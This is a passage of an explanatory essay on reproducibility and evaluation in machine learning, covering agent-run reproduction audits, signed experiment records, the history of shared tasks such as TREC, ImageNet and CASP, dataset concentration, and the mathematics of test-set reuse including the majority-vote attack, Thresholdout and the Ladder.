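Gundersen and colleagues got no result for five of the ten data-only papers they failed to reproduce. They list the 40-hour limit as a cause of failure for seven of the ten. There was only one paper for which they completed every experiment and got results that disagreed with the published ones. In 76 of the 400 agent runs, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but got a result too far from the published number. Salunkhe and colleagues say they can't tell how many of these reflect an agent's error and how many reflect ordinary variation between seeds and machines, because no human repeated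 the experiments on the same computers.

Some shortfall is likely even when a method works as described. If authors report the best score from several runs of a model, a rerun will usually score lower. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2021 study of language processing in which experiments repeated under the same conditions gave worse results than the originals more often than better ones.

Press coverage tends to lose these distinctions. In July 2026 SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, used agents to examine the 168 ICML 2026 papers selected for talks, about 0.7% of all submissions. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* ("OpenAI researcher: we no longer read papers", 2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that SAI completed 105 reproductions and that only eight papers had more than 80% of their claims reproduced. The median cost of a full reproduction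 was about $8,900, and for 17 papers it exceeded $100,000, which explains why reviewers don't attempt one. The article's headline suggests a more damning result than these figures support.

A second report, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), uses a different denominator, the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, and warns readers not to confuse a failed reproduction with fraud. Four papers relied on models that their owners have since taken offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly, whether or not the results were right. Other findings look worse for the authors. One paper reported that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure for the released model was 6.31%. The authors may have uploaded the wrong version, and asking them would probably settle it.

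In the STAI-X 2026 audit, the organisers used an agent to examine 133 figures and tables from 36 papers before publication, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. The agent recorded separately whether it had reproduced the result and whether the authors needed to do anything. It couldn't produce any output for 85 of the 133 results. In 68 of those cases it concluded that the authors had nothing to fix, often because the full experiment would have taken too long, so four out of five entries in a list of failed reproductions would have been false alarms. It produced output for the other 48 results, but still found three that needed a correction or explanation.

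### What a completed checklist does to an audit

Dong and colleagues, who ran the STAI-X audit, also tested whether the checklists that authors filled in influenced the agent. These checklists were more specific than the ones at large conferences. For every figure and table, authors gave the command that produces it, the expected output and running time, the acceptable deviation, and whether the released material could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all.

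The researchers ran the agent on the 39 results in the ten papers where the audit had found problems, three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent's assessments called for something from the authors in 84 of 117 cases (72%) with blank checklists and 68 of 117 (58%) with completed ones.

Fewer requests could mean that the checklists saved everyone time. If authors have already said that their data is private and that the code runs only on a small sample, there is no point in asking them why the full table can't be reproduced. But fewer requests could also mean that the agent missed problems, as happened with one paper. The authors' checklist included an instruction to assemble a table from saved results, and all three agents with that checklist did so and stopped there. An agent with a blank checklist traced the numbers back to the program that generated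 the data and discovered that the program used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

For three results, a completed checklist led to more requests. One paper's authors had promised a script that turned out to be missing. The agents that knew of the promise asked for the script every time, while one with a blank form decided that it wasn't essential. Another paper accounted for nine of the twenty problems in the original audit. Its authors had listed several scripts as available that weren't in the submitted code, but they supplied them when asked and corrected the checklist. STAI-X would not publish a paper with unresolved problems, so authors submitting there had a much stronger reason to respond than authors who only tick a box at submission.

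The comparison covers only ten papers, chosen because they had problems, and the agent wasn't entirely consistent. In three runs on the same completed checklists, it found 22, 25 and 21 results in need of attention. But an answer as specific as "Run this command and expect 0.80 within ten minutes" can at least be tested, unlike "Yes, we describe our experiments."

Answers of that kind would also have helped Salunkhe and colleagues. The NeurIPS form has a question about computing resources, but the researchers could take the cost of the chosen experiment directly from only 20 of the 100 papers and had to estimate it for the other 80.

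### Errors that a rerun can't reveal

A result can be reproducible and still be wrong, and leakage is the clearest example. Suppose the bird team reports 84% accuracy because near-copies of its training photographs ended up in the test set, and its model would get only 76% of new birds right. Anyone who runs the team's code on its data will get 84% again, and the reproduction will count as a complete success.

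*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* recounts a survey of machine learning-based research by Kapoor and Narayanan, which found leakage errors in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. Rerunning the code in those papers would have repeated the errors. To find them, someone has to check how the test data was produced, or rebuild the experiment from its description, as Raff did, without reusing the original data split. A newly collected test set can also reveal them.

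Kapoor and colleagues later drew up REFORMS, a 32-item checklist for scientists who use machine learning in their own fields. Nineteen researchers from computer science, social science and biomedicine agreed on the items, which cover leakage, evaluation design and the reporting of uncertainty. Like the other forms, REFORMS relies on self-reporting. That matters less for leakage because it is usually an honest mistake, and a scientist who has to explain why the test data is independent of the training data may notice the error.

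### Signed records of experiments

The 2026 position paper that recounts the leakage survey proposes a technical answer to a different problem, dishonest authors. Mamadou Keita and Christopher Homan of the Rochester Institute of Technology, who wrote it, want conferences to require that every experiment be logged in a record the researchers can't alter afterwards. They also built K-Veritas, the tool they present as the official implementation of the idea, so they have a stake in its adoption.

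An observing program runs alongside the experiment and records the hardware, the processor load, the results, and hashes of the code and settings. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes completely if anyone edits the file. The program never reads the data, which may be confidential. An independent service then signs the whole record with a key that the authors don't have. Anyone can later check that the numbers in the paper match the signed record.

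Keita and Homan state the guarantee formally. Let $R$ be the record of the run that the observer saw, and let $R^*$ be a record that a cheating author submits with a signature $\sigma^*$. Then

$$\Pr\left[\text{Verify}(R^*, \sigma^*) = 1 \text{ and } R^* \neq R\right] \leq \varepsilon_{\text{sig}} + \varepsilon_{\text{hash}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{sig}}$ is the chance of forging a signature and $\varepsilon_{\text{hash}}$ is the chance of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero with standard methods. An author who changes 84.2% to 86.2% in the paper after the run would therefore be caught, provided that someone compares the two.

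Cherry-picking is harder to prevent. An author could run an experiment fifty times and submit the record of the luckiest run. K-Veritas therefore registers every run under the observer, including failed and interrupted ones, so that readers can see how many there were. Keita and Homan concede that this doesn't cover runs outside the observer. An author can try configurations unobserved and then repeat the best one under the observer with the same seed.

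The formula also guarantees only that nobody has changed the record since the observer made it. An author could train a real model and add one line to the program that raises the printed accuracy by two points. The processors would be as busy as in an honest experiment, and the service would sign the inflated result. Keita and Homan remark that someone who fakes a computation this heavy "does most of the work of real research". This is true only of the computing, since research is hard mainly because researchers can't choose their results. If the author released the code, readers could find the extra line, but they could then also rerun the program. A manipulated operating system could also deceive the observer, as the paper acknowledges.

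Nor would a signed record reveal leakage. The observer doesn't look at the data, so it would certify the bird team's 84% without objection.

The case for a requirement also depends on how common invented results are, and there is little evidence of their frequency in machine learning. Keita and Homan cite a review of surveys in which about 2% of scientists, across many fields, admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. People underreport such behavior, so the true share is probably higher. Keita and Homan also print two tables of results, ask readers which one is real, and then reveal that they made up both. This shows that fake results can look plausible, but not that readers can't tell fake results from real ones, because neither table was real.

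The 2026 audits mostly found missing code, broken software and papers that didn't match their programs. A signature would help with the mismatches if authors also had to publish the code that the record refers to. For missing code and broken software, a conference would get more from having someone try to run the code, as STAI-X did. When Dong and colleagues repeated that audit, an agent took a median of about 40 minutes per paper.

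## Evidence from the history of shared tasks

Outside scoring makes the results of a shared task easier to trust than authors' own reports. Supporters also claim that shared tasks make a field advance faster. The evidence for this comes mostly from the histories of a few famous competitions.

### The case for shared tasks

The linguist Mark Liberman and the statistician David Donoho have given the best-known version of the argument. They begin with John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs who reviewed American research on machine translation in the 1960s. Pierce thought the field was prone to "glamor and deceit", because researchers admired elegant theories of language and paid too little attention to whether the translations were good. After the review, US funding for machine translation nearly disappeared. When DARPA, the US military's research agency, built up its speech and language programmes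 in the 1980s, it had its contractors test their systems on the same data. A government standards laboratory, now called NIST, organised the tests.

Donoho describes the same arrangement as in the bird competition, with public training data and a referee who scores entries on hidden data. Funders can then see what their money has bought without judging theories, and researchers can see which of their rivals' ideas worked and build on them.

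In Liberman's experience, error rates in such programmes fall by a fairly constant percentage each year until they approach a limit set by the task and the data. If errors fall by 10% a year, a system that gets 40% of words wrong will get 14% wrong ten years later. Each year's gain is small, and if every team used its own data, nobody could tell whether a gain of that size came from a better system or from easier recordings.

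Donoho also claims that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that used shared tasks systematically. Even if this is true, the tasks may not be the cause. A shared task needs plenty of examples and answers that a referee can score automatically. A program that learns from examples needs the same things, so problems that suit shared tasks would have suited machine learning anyway.

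### Speech recognition and text search

In 1987, DARPA's contractors took an early round of common speech recognition tests, on spoken queries with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Later tests used newspaper articles read aloud and telephone conversations. A decade later, *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clearly recorded read speech. On telephone conversations, machines got about 43% of words wrong and people about 4%. In 2016, Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9% on a similar test, the same as its professional transcribers.

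Much of that improvement came from outside the evaluation programme. In 2011 Microsoft researchers replaced the standard statistical model of speech sounds with a deep neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable numbers. With the same training recordings, the error rate on one test of telephone speech fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Other researchers could see from the test that the method worked, but it came from academic work on neural networks, and graphics processors made the networks practical to train.

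The organisers' clearest contribution was data. In *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (2022), Cieri, Liberman and colleagues explain that the Linguistic Data Consortium began in 1992 because poor access to data was holding back language technology. Its early work included supplying documents for the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual NIST competition in searching large collections of text.

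Before TREC, the largest collection in common use had about 12,000 documents, and research groups rarely compared results on the same collection. Donna Harman of NIST wanted one with a million documents. Liberman recalls in Language Log's *TREC* (2025) that the documents arrived as truckloads of magnetic tape, sometimes in formats that were nearly impossible to read. According to Harman's *Overview of TREC-1*, about 750,000 documents were ready for the first competition in November 1992, in which 25 groups took part.

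The competing systems also helped produce the answer key. Nobody could read 750,000 documents for each of 50 search topics, so NIST collected the top 100 or so documents that each system found for a topic, had people judge those, and counted the rest as irrelevant. A single laboratory could have bought the tapes, but it would have had only its own system's results from which to choose documents to judge.

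Search improved quickly in TREC's first years. Scores from different years aren't comparable, because the topics changed, but a group at Cornell University kept a frozen copy of the system it entered in each of the first eight competitions. It then ran all eight versions on all eight test collections, so every version searched for the same topics. Voorhees's *TREC* (2007) reports that the latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest.

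The improvement then seems to have stopped. In *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (2009), Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues collected scores from 108 papers published between 1998 and 2008 that used TREC collections. Many papers claimed significant gains, but scores on the main search task showed no upward trend. Only three papers beat the best automatic system from the original competition. Authors typically compared a new method with a weak older one, so each paper could report an improvement even though the field as a whole was not improving.

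TREC last ran its original search task in 1999. Until then, every group was tested on new topics each year and compared with the best rival systems. Researchers who later reused the old collections could choose which systems to compare theirs with. The stall in progress may therefore reflect the loss of organised competition, but the easy improvements may also have run out.

### ImageNet, 2010 to 2012

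ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released in 2009. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran an annual competition on part of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A system could name five categories for each test image, and its answer counted as an error if the correct category wasn't among them. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto, later known as AlexNet, cut it to 15.3%, while the next-best team had 26.2%.

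*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that AlexNet's victory is the accepted starting point of the shift to deep learning. The data was part of the reason for its success, since a network with 60 million adjustable numbers would have learned far less from earlier labelled collections, which typically held tens of thousands of images. Computing power also mattered. The Toronto team trained each network for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games, and training on ordinary processors would have been impractical. The network's basic design already existed in the 1980s.

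However, the data can't explain the gap between first and second place, because every team was given the same training images. The Toronto team used additional ImageNet pictures for part of its winning entry, but its error rate without them was still 16.4%. The competition therefore isolated the effect of method and computing power, which separate papers on different datasets couldn't have done.

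Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, argues in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that deep learning carried a stigma, and that it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark to change people's minds. He thinks adoption might have taken many more years without such benchmarks.

### Protein structures

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out, or soon will, but haven't published. Competitors predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. Since these results aren't public when the predictions are due, no model can have trained on them.

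The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the chain is close to its correct position. A predicted structure that scores around 90 is roughly as accurate as one determined by experiment. For the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to use as a template, the best team's median score never rose much above 40 between 2006 and 2016. DeepMind entered in 2018 with AlphaFold and scored nearly 60 on these proteins. In 2020, its redesigned system scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 across all proteins.

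CASP's rules hardly changed during those years, so they can't explain the sudden rise after 2016. The data, computing power and funding did change. DeepMind trained the 2020 system on about 170,000 known structures, which laboratories around the world had produced over five decades, mostly with public money. It also used huge databases of protein sequences from related species, which help predict structure because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together. Training took a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's specialised processors, and DeepMind could pay a large team to work on the problem.

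CASP allowed people to believe DeepMind's result at once. DeepMind was new to biology, and people would justifiably have been suspicious of a claim based on proteins it had chosen itself. The organisers announced the result in November 2020, but DeepMind didn't publish the full method and code until July 2021. In the meantime, biologists knew that the system worked but couldn't rebuild it.

### What would have happened without the tasks

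None of these histories has a comparison group, so Wilson's claim that adoption would have been slower without ImageNet is informed speculation. Koch and Peterson (2024) put more weight on other causes in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They argue that deep learning took over because it benefited most from large datasets and faster computers, although they also credit benchmarking with preparing the field for it.

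Deep learning had won competitions elsewhere before it won ImageNet. Besides the speech results, a Swiss team's neural network recognised 99.46% of the test images in a 2011 competition on German traffic signs, compared with 98.84% for people. Deep learning would probably have spread without ImageNet, perhaps a few years later. But the traffic sign competition was also a shared task, so it is weak evidence of how the field would have developed without shared tasks.

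In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) asked search researchers to estimate how much of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009 was due to TREC. Their average estimate was 32%. The report also estimated that every dollar spent on TREC brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits.

These estimates are weak evidence, because nearly all the respondents had used TREC's materials and no one can directly observe how much of an improvement is due to TREC. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told the same investigators that TREC had revitalised search research but had mattered less to web search from the early 2000s, when its collections were much smaller than those of the search companies. Those years make up most of the period that the 32% estimate covers.

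Writers also tend to choose competitions that ended well. CASP had the same rules during its decade of little progress on hard proteins as it did when AlphaFold succeeded, and if it had ended in 2016, few people would cite it as proof that competitions work. A better study would list all shared tasks launched in some period, including the forgotten ones, and compare progress on them with progress on similar problems without a shared task. It would still have to account for organisers choosing problems on which they expect progress.

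### Competitions for generative AI

Language models train on much of the internet, including many published test sets, and this has renewed the argument for organised competitions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should count test data as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. By that rule, a published benchmark almost immediately stops being a valid test of these models.

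They recommend competitions in which all teams face a new task at the same time, preferably one whose answers don't exist yet. CASP has worked this way since 1994. More recently, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize freezes the submitted models for three months, then tests them on software problems that programmers have reported in the meantime.

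The argument about new data is sound, and CASP is good evidence for it. But all eleven authors work or have worked at Kaggle, a Google-owned company that hosts such competitions, and calling competitions the "gold standard" is generous. Their own examples include serious leaks. In a contest to detect simulated alien signals, the organisers processed the files in order of their labels, so competitors could read the answers from the timestamps. Sculley and colleagues reply that with thousands of teams looking, someone soon finds and reports any leak. This is plausible for leaks that competitors discuss openly, but a team that finds one also has a reason to keep quiet.

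A bigger limitation is that the safest format, which runs each entry on the organisers' computers with no network connection, excludes commercial models unless their owners hand them over. The first winner of the Konwinski Prize, announced in July 2025, solved only 7.5% of the problems, while the best systems scored about 75% on a well-known public benchmark of the same type. Contamination of the public benchmark may explain part of the gap. But the prize also restricted entrants to open models and modest computing power, and its problems may have been harder, so we can't tell from the two scores how much of the gap is due to contamination.

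One-off tests also make results harder to reproduce. Sculley and colleagues accept this, and say the field should put protection from leaks ahead of reproducibility if it can't have both. But a model released a month after a one-off test's deadline has no score comparable with the others. Running old models again on each new test, as with TREC's frozen systems, would partly solve this. That works only while the old models remain available, and companies regularly withdraw theirs.

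### Concentration on a few datasets

Critics of benchmarks worry that researchers compete on too few of them. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this for 133 types of task, such as recognising faces, using 26,691 papers listed on the website Papers With Code. For each task they computed a Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for income inequality. If $x_i$ is the number of times that papers used dataset $i$, and there are $n$ datasets, the version corrected for small samples is

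$$G_s = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_j x_j}.$$

The corrected Gini coefficient is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. Suppose a task has four datasets, with 70, 10, 10 and 10 uses. The double sum is 360 and the denominator is 800, which gives 0.45. The correction raises this to 0.60.

The median task in 2020 had that value. After allowing for the size and age of tasks, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In the example, an increase of that size would raise the leading dataset's share from about 62% to 70%. The increase was smaller in language processing. Twelve institutions, mostly elite universities and large companies, had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses. In most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets built for other tasks.

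*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found a similar pattern among datasets with first results in 2018. The most popular 22% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the rest combined. For image datasets, the figure was 21%. Like the earlier study, it relied on Papers With Code, which Meta closed in 2025, so an update would need another source.

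Defenders can reply that concentrating on a few datasets makes comparison possible. Koch and colleagues themselves point out that shared datasets spare poorer laboratories the cost of collecting and labelling data. In search research after 1998, by contrast, authors kept combining and trimming the original test collections. Armstrong and colleagues found 83 different collections in 108 papers, and this variety helped to hide the lack of progress.

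The strongest part of the criticism is that if a dozen institutions supply most of the data, their interests and blind spots shape what everyone else works on. Koch and Peterson add that when publication depends on a record score, improving a proven method is the safest choice, and that other approaches to AI faded partly for this reason. The Gini coefficients are consistent with that explanation but don't test it, because they only measure which datasets researchers used and can't show which ideas researchers abandoned.

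### Ranking by a single number

A leaderboard normally ranks systems by accuracy alone. *Utility Is in the Eye of the User* (2020), by Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky, compares this with what users want. A user gives up some accuracy for a model that is smaller, faster or cheaper to run, but none of these affects its rank. Suppose one bird classifier gets 84.2% right and needs a large server, while another gets 84.0% right and runs on a phone. Nearly every birdwatcher would prefer the second, but it ranks lower.

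A leaderboard also gives no credit for matching the record at a tenth of the cost, so researchers have little reason to try. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggested that leaderboards require teams to report figures such as model size, energy use and speed. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) also complains that costs are ignored, so the criticism evidently still has supporters.

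The usual defence of ranking models by accuracy alone is that researchers can make accurate models more efficient later. DistilBERT, a 2019 language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept about 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters. Organisers can also write rules that reward smaller systems. EfficientQA, a 2020 question-answering competition, had separate categories for systems under 6 gigabytes, systems under 500 megabytes, and the smallest system that could answer 25% of the questions correctly. These examples suggest that the problem is how organisers usually design leaderboards, not shared tasks themselves. However, no single ranking can suit users who weigh accuracy and efficiency differently.

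### How the choice of tasks changes the winner

Many benchmarks average the scores from several tasks. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google showed that the choice of tasks can change which method ranks first. The Long Range Arena, a 2020 benchmark that Dehghani helped build, is a simple example. It compares designs for models that process long inputs. In one task, ListOps, models must work out the result of nested operations on lists of numbers. Four others involve classifying texts, matching documents, recognising images and tracing paths. The averages below leave out a sixth task, which every model failed.

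| Model | ListOps | Average of the other four | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird | 36.1 | 59.8 | 55.0 |
| Transformer | 36.4 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| Performer | 18.0 | 59.8 | 51.4 |
| Sparse Transformer | 17.1 | 59.8 | 51.2 |

The standard Transformer beats the Performer by 3 points when all five tasks are included, but loses by 0.9 points when ListOps is removed. Removing ListOps also moves the Sparse Transformer from eighth of eleven models to a virtual tie for first. A team that had developed the Performer could honestly report either a win or a loss against the standard design, depending on whether its benchmark included ListOps.

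*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites the related concern that a benchmark that dominates a field favours methods that already happen to suit it. Researchers may then abandon a method that would have done better on other problems.

Defenders can answer that organisers fix the tasks before the competition, so no team can choose tasks that favour its own method. Large differences also depend less on which tasks are chosen. AlphaFold's lead in 2020 was so big that dropping a few proteins would not have changed the winner. The reversal in the table reflects a real weakness, since the Performer does only half as well as the Transformer on ListOps. Whether that weakness should decide the ranking depends on what people will use the model for, and publishing the score for each task lets them judge.

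## Mathematical results on reusing a test set

Adaptive overfitting makes scores inaccurate, unlike the choice of tasks, which can reverse a ranking even when every score is accurate. Theorists have worked out how large this error can get, and it depends less on how many models people test than on whether they look at earlier scores before building the next model.

### Models fixed in advance

The typical error of a single score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is at most half a percentage point for 10,000 items. Unlucky test sets produce larger errors, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often this happens. If $S$ is the score and $p$ the true accuracy, then

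$$\Pr\left[\,|S - p| > \varepsilon\,\right] \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 10,000 items, setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that a single score is within 1.4 points of its true value at least 95% of the time.

Now suppose that a team tests $k$ models, all of which it built before seeing any score. The chance that at least one score is badly wrong is no more than the sum of the separate chances. This rule, called the union bound, multiplies the right-hand side by $k$. If the team accepts a failure probability of $\delta$, all $k$ scores are within

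$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the truth. The error grows as $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, which is very slow. With 10,000 items and 95% confidence, it is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proved that no method of estimating the best model's accuracy can have a worst-case error that grows more slowly than this.

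### Why looking at the scores breaks the guarantee

The union bound adds up the chances of failure over a list of models, and that list must be fixed before testing. If a team sees its first score before building its second model, the second model can depend on that score. A score on $n$ items can take $n+1$ values, so there are up to $n+1$ possible second models, $(n+1)^2$ possible third models, and $(n+1)^{k-1}$ possible models in round $k$.

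The bound still holds if it covers every model the team might have built. With $k$ models tested on $n$ items, the logarithm of the number of possible models is roughly $k \log n$, so the error is of order $\sqrt{k\log(n)/n}$. For 1,000 models and 10,000 items, this guarantees only that scores are within 68 points of their true values, which is too loose to be useful.

Researchers have studied test-set reuse formally since *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). A simple attack shows that the useless guarantee mostly reflects a real problem rather than a weak proof.

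### The majority-vote attack

Suppose a two-class test set has 10,000 items with labels chosen by coin flip, so no classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on new items. An attacker can't see the labels, but the leaderboard reports the exact accuracy of every submission.

1. The attacker submits 1,000 classifiers that guess at random. Their scores average 50% and typically miss it by half a point. The largest of 1,000 such errors is usually a little over three times the typical one, so the best classifier scores about 51.6%.
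2. The attacker reverses every answer of each classifier that scored below 50%. One that scored 49.4% would now score 50.6%. The average distance from 50% was 0.4 points, so the classifiers now average 50.4%.
3. For each item, the attacker takes a majority vote of the 1,000 classifiers. On average, 504 of them are right. The number varies between items, typically by about 16, so the majority is right unless the count falls more than 4 below its average. By the normal distribution, that makes the majority right on about 60% of the items.
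4. The attacker submits the majority's answers, and the leaderboard shows 60%. On new items the same procedure is right 50% of the time.

The first 1,000 submissions don't depend on any score, so the 2.3-point limit applies to them. Only the last submission uses the feedback, and its score is 10 points too high.

The same steps work with symbols. After the reversals, the average classifier is right on a share $1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$ more than half of the items. The vote therefore has an average of $k/\sqrt{2\pi n}$ correct answers above half, and the count typically varies by $\sqrt{k}/2$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the final score is

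$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}},$$

where the approximation holds when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. For 10,000 items, this gives:

| Random classifiers | Best single score | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) state in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that inflation of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ is also the worst possible in a two-class problem.

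Blum and Hardt's version of the attack discards the classifiers that score below 50% instead of reversing them. This leaves half as many votes and would give 57% in the example. Rounding the scores doesn't stop the attack unless the rounding is very coarse. Their theorem covers any leaderboard whose scores are accurate to within $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is one percentage point for a test set of 10,000 items. Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places. Reserving part of the test set for the final ranking protects that ranking, because the attacker has learned nothing about those labels. The public leaderboard would still be wrong throughout the competition.

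Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the attack resembles the common practice of combining the models that did best on a test set. Nobody submits 1,000 random guesses by accident, but an honest team that combines its best models could inflate its score in the same way, though probably by much less.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to answer many questions about a test set (a "holdout") while revealing very little about its labels. Analysts can see the training set, but they can use the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each classifier that an analyst submits, the algorithm does the following:

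1. It computes the classifier's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it reports the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise it reports the holdout accuracy with some random noise added, and reduces a fixed budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

It also adds noise to the threshold, so that analysts can't work out the exact gap from which kind of answer they get.

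The majority-vote attack fails against this algorithm. A random classifier scores about 50% on both sets, so the attacker sees only its training accuracy, which contains no information about the holdout labels. If the attacker combines the classifiers, the vote might score 60% on a training set of the same size but would score about 50% on the holdout. That gap exceeds the threshold, so the algorithm reports roughly 50%.

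The proof relies on differential privacy, a property that Dwork and colleagues borrowed from research on confidential data. Replacing any one test item would barely change the probability of any answer, so an analyst who sees only the answers can't learn enough about individual items to overfit to them. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit the training set grows more slowly than the square of the holdout's size.

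Taken literally, the theorem requires about 70 million holdout items to give an analyst 1,000 answers within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. About 2,100 items would be enough for 1,000 models fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and they chose much less cautious ones for their own experiment.

In that experiment, a simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the analyst essentially didn't overfit to the holdout. When the researchers made 20 attributes informative, the analyst could still find a good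 classifier using Thresholdout.

Answers can be off by as much as the threshold. An error of 4 points is acceptable for detecting serious overfitting but too large for ranking two models that differ by half a point.

More generally, Feldman and colleagues report that adding noise reduces the worst-case inflation from order $\sqrt{k/n}$ to roughly $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, where $k$ is the number of adaptive submissions and $n$ is the number of test examples. Ignoring constants, 10,000 submissions with noise produce the same worst-case inflation as 100 without it. But under standard assumptions from cryptography, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than $n^2$ adaptively chosen questions.

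### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt avoided that limit by asking for less. A leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, handles each team separately:

1. It scores the team's new submission on the hidden test set.
2. If the score beats the team's previous best by more than a fixed margin, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
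3. Otherwise it shows the previous best again.

However the team chooses its submissions, the published score is very likely to be within order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the true accuracy of its best model. The proof counts possible histories, as in the argument about looking at scores. With a margin of 5 points, the published score can improve only about 20 times. The timing of those improvements and the new scores then determine the whole history of 1,000 submissions. There are about $2^{360}$ possible histories, compared with about $2^{13{,}000}$ when the leaderboard gives exact scores. For 10,000 items, the union bound then gives a maximum error of about 16 points, including the margin, instead of the 68 points for exact scores.

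A possible error of 16 points is still too large to be useful, but the Ladder does much better against the known attack. Among 1,000 random classifiers, typically only seven or eight set a new record, even with no margin. The attacker learns nothing useful about the others, and a vote among the record-setters would score about 52% instead of 60%. Blum and Hardt also found only a small bias when they simulated an attack designed for the Ladder.

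The Ladder's guarantee improves slowly with more data. Halving the possible error takes eight times as many test items, compared with four times as many for models fixed in advance. Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) improved the rate somewhat by adding noise. It also showed that any further improvement would also advance the general problem of answering adaptive questions, on which researchers had made little progress for years.

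The Ladder also gives a team no feedback on a real improvement smaller than the margin. Blum and Hardt's practical version therefore sets the margin with a statistical test that compares the new submission with the old one item by item. The margin shrinks when the two make similar errors. Blum and Hardt recomputed the leaderboards of a Kaggle competition on photo quality from its 1,785 valid submissions, and the top ten hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm, but not that it was needed.

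Teams can weaken the protection by opening extra accounts, since each account has its own best score to beat. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running the algorithm once for each rank on the leaderboard instead of once for each team.

### Problems with many classes

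The attack works well on two-class problems because a wrong answer is as informative as a right one. If a classifier predicts "cat" and is wrong, the label must be "dog". With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, a wrong answer would leave 999 possibilities. A random classifier also gets only about 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images right, give or take 7, so its score reveals very little about any particular image.

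Feldman and colleagues proved that with $m$ classes, inflation is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k \log n}{n m}}$$

as long as $k$ is not too large. The same inflation therefore takes at least about $m$ times as many submissions as with two classes. Their own best practical attack needs about $m^2$ times as many, and they suspect that no attack of its type can do much better.

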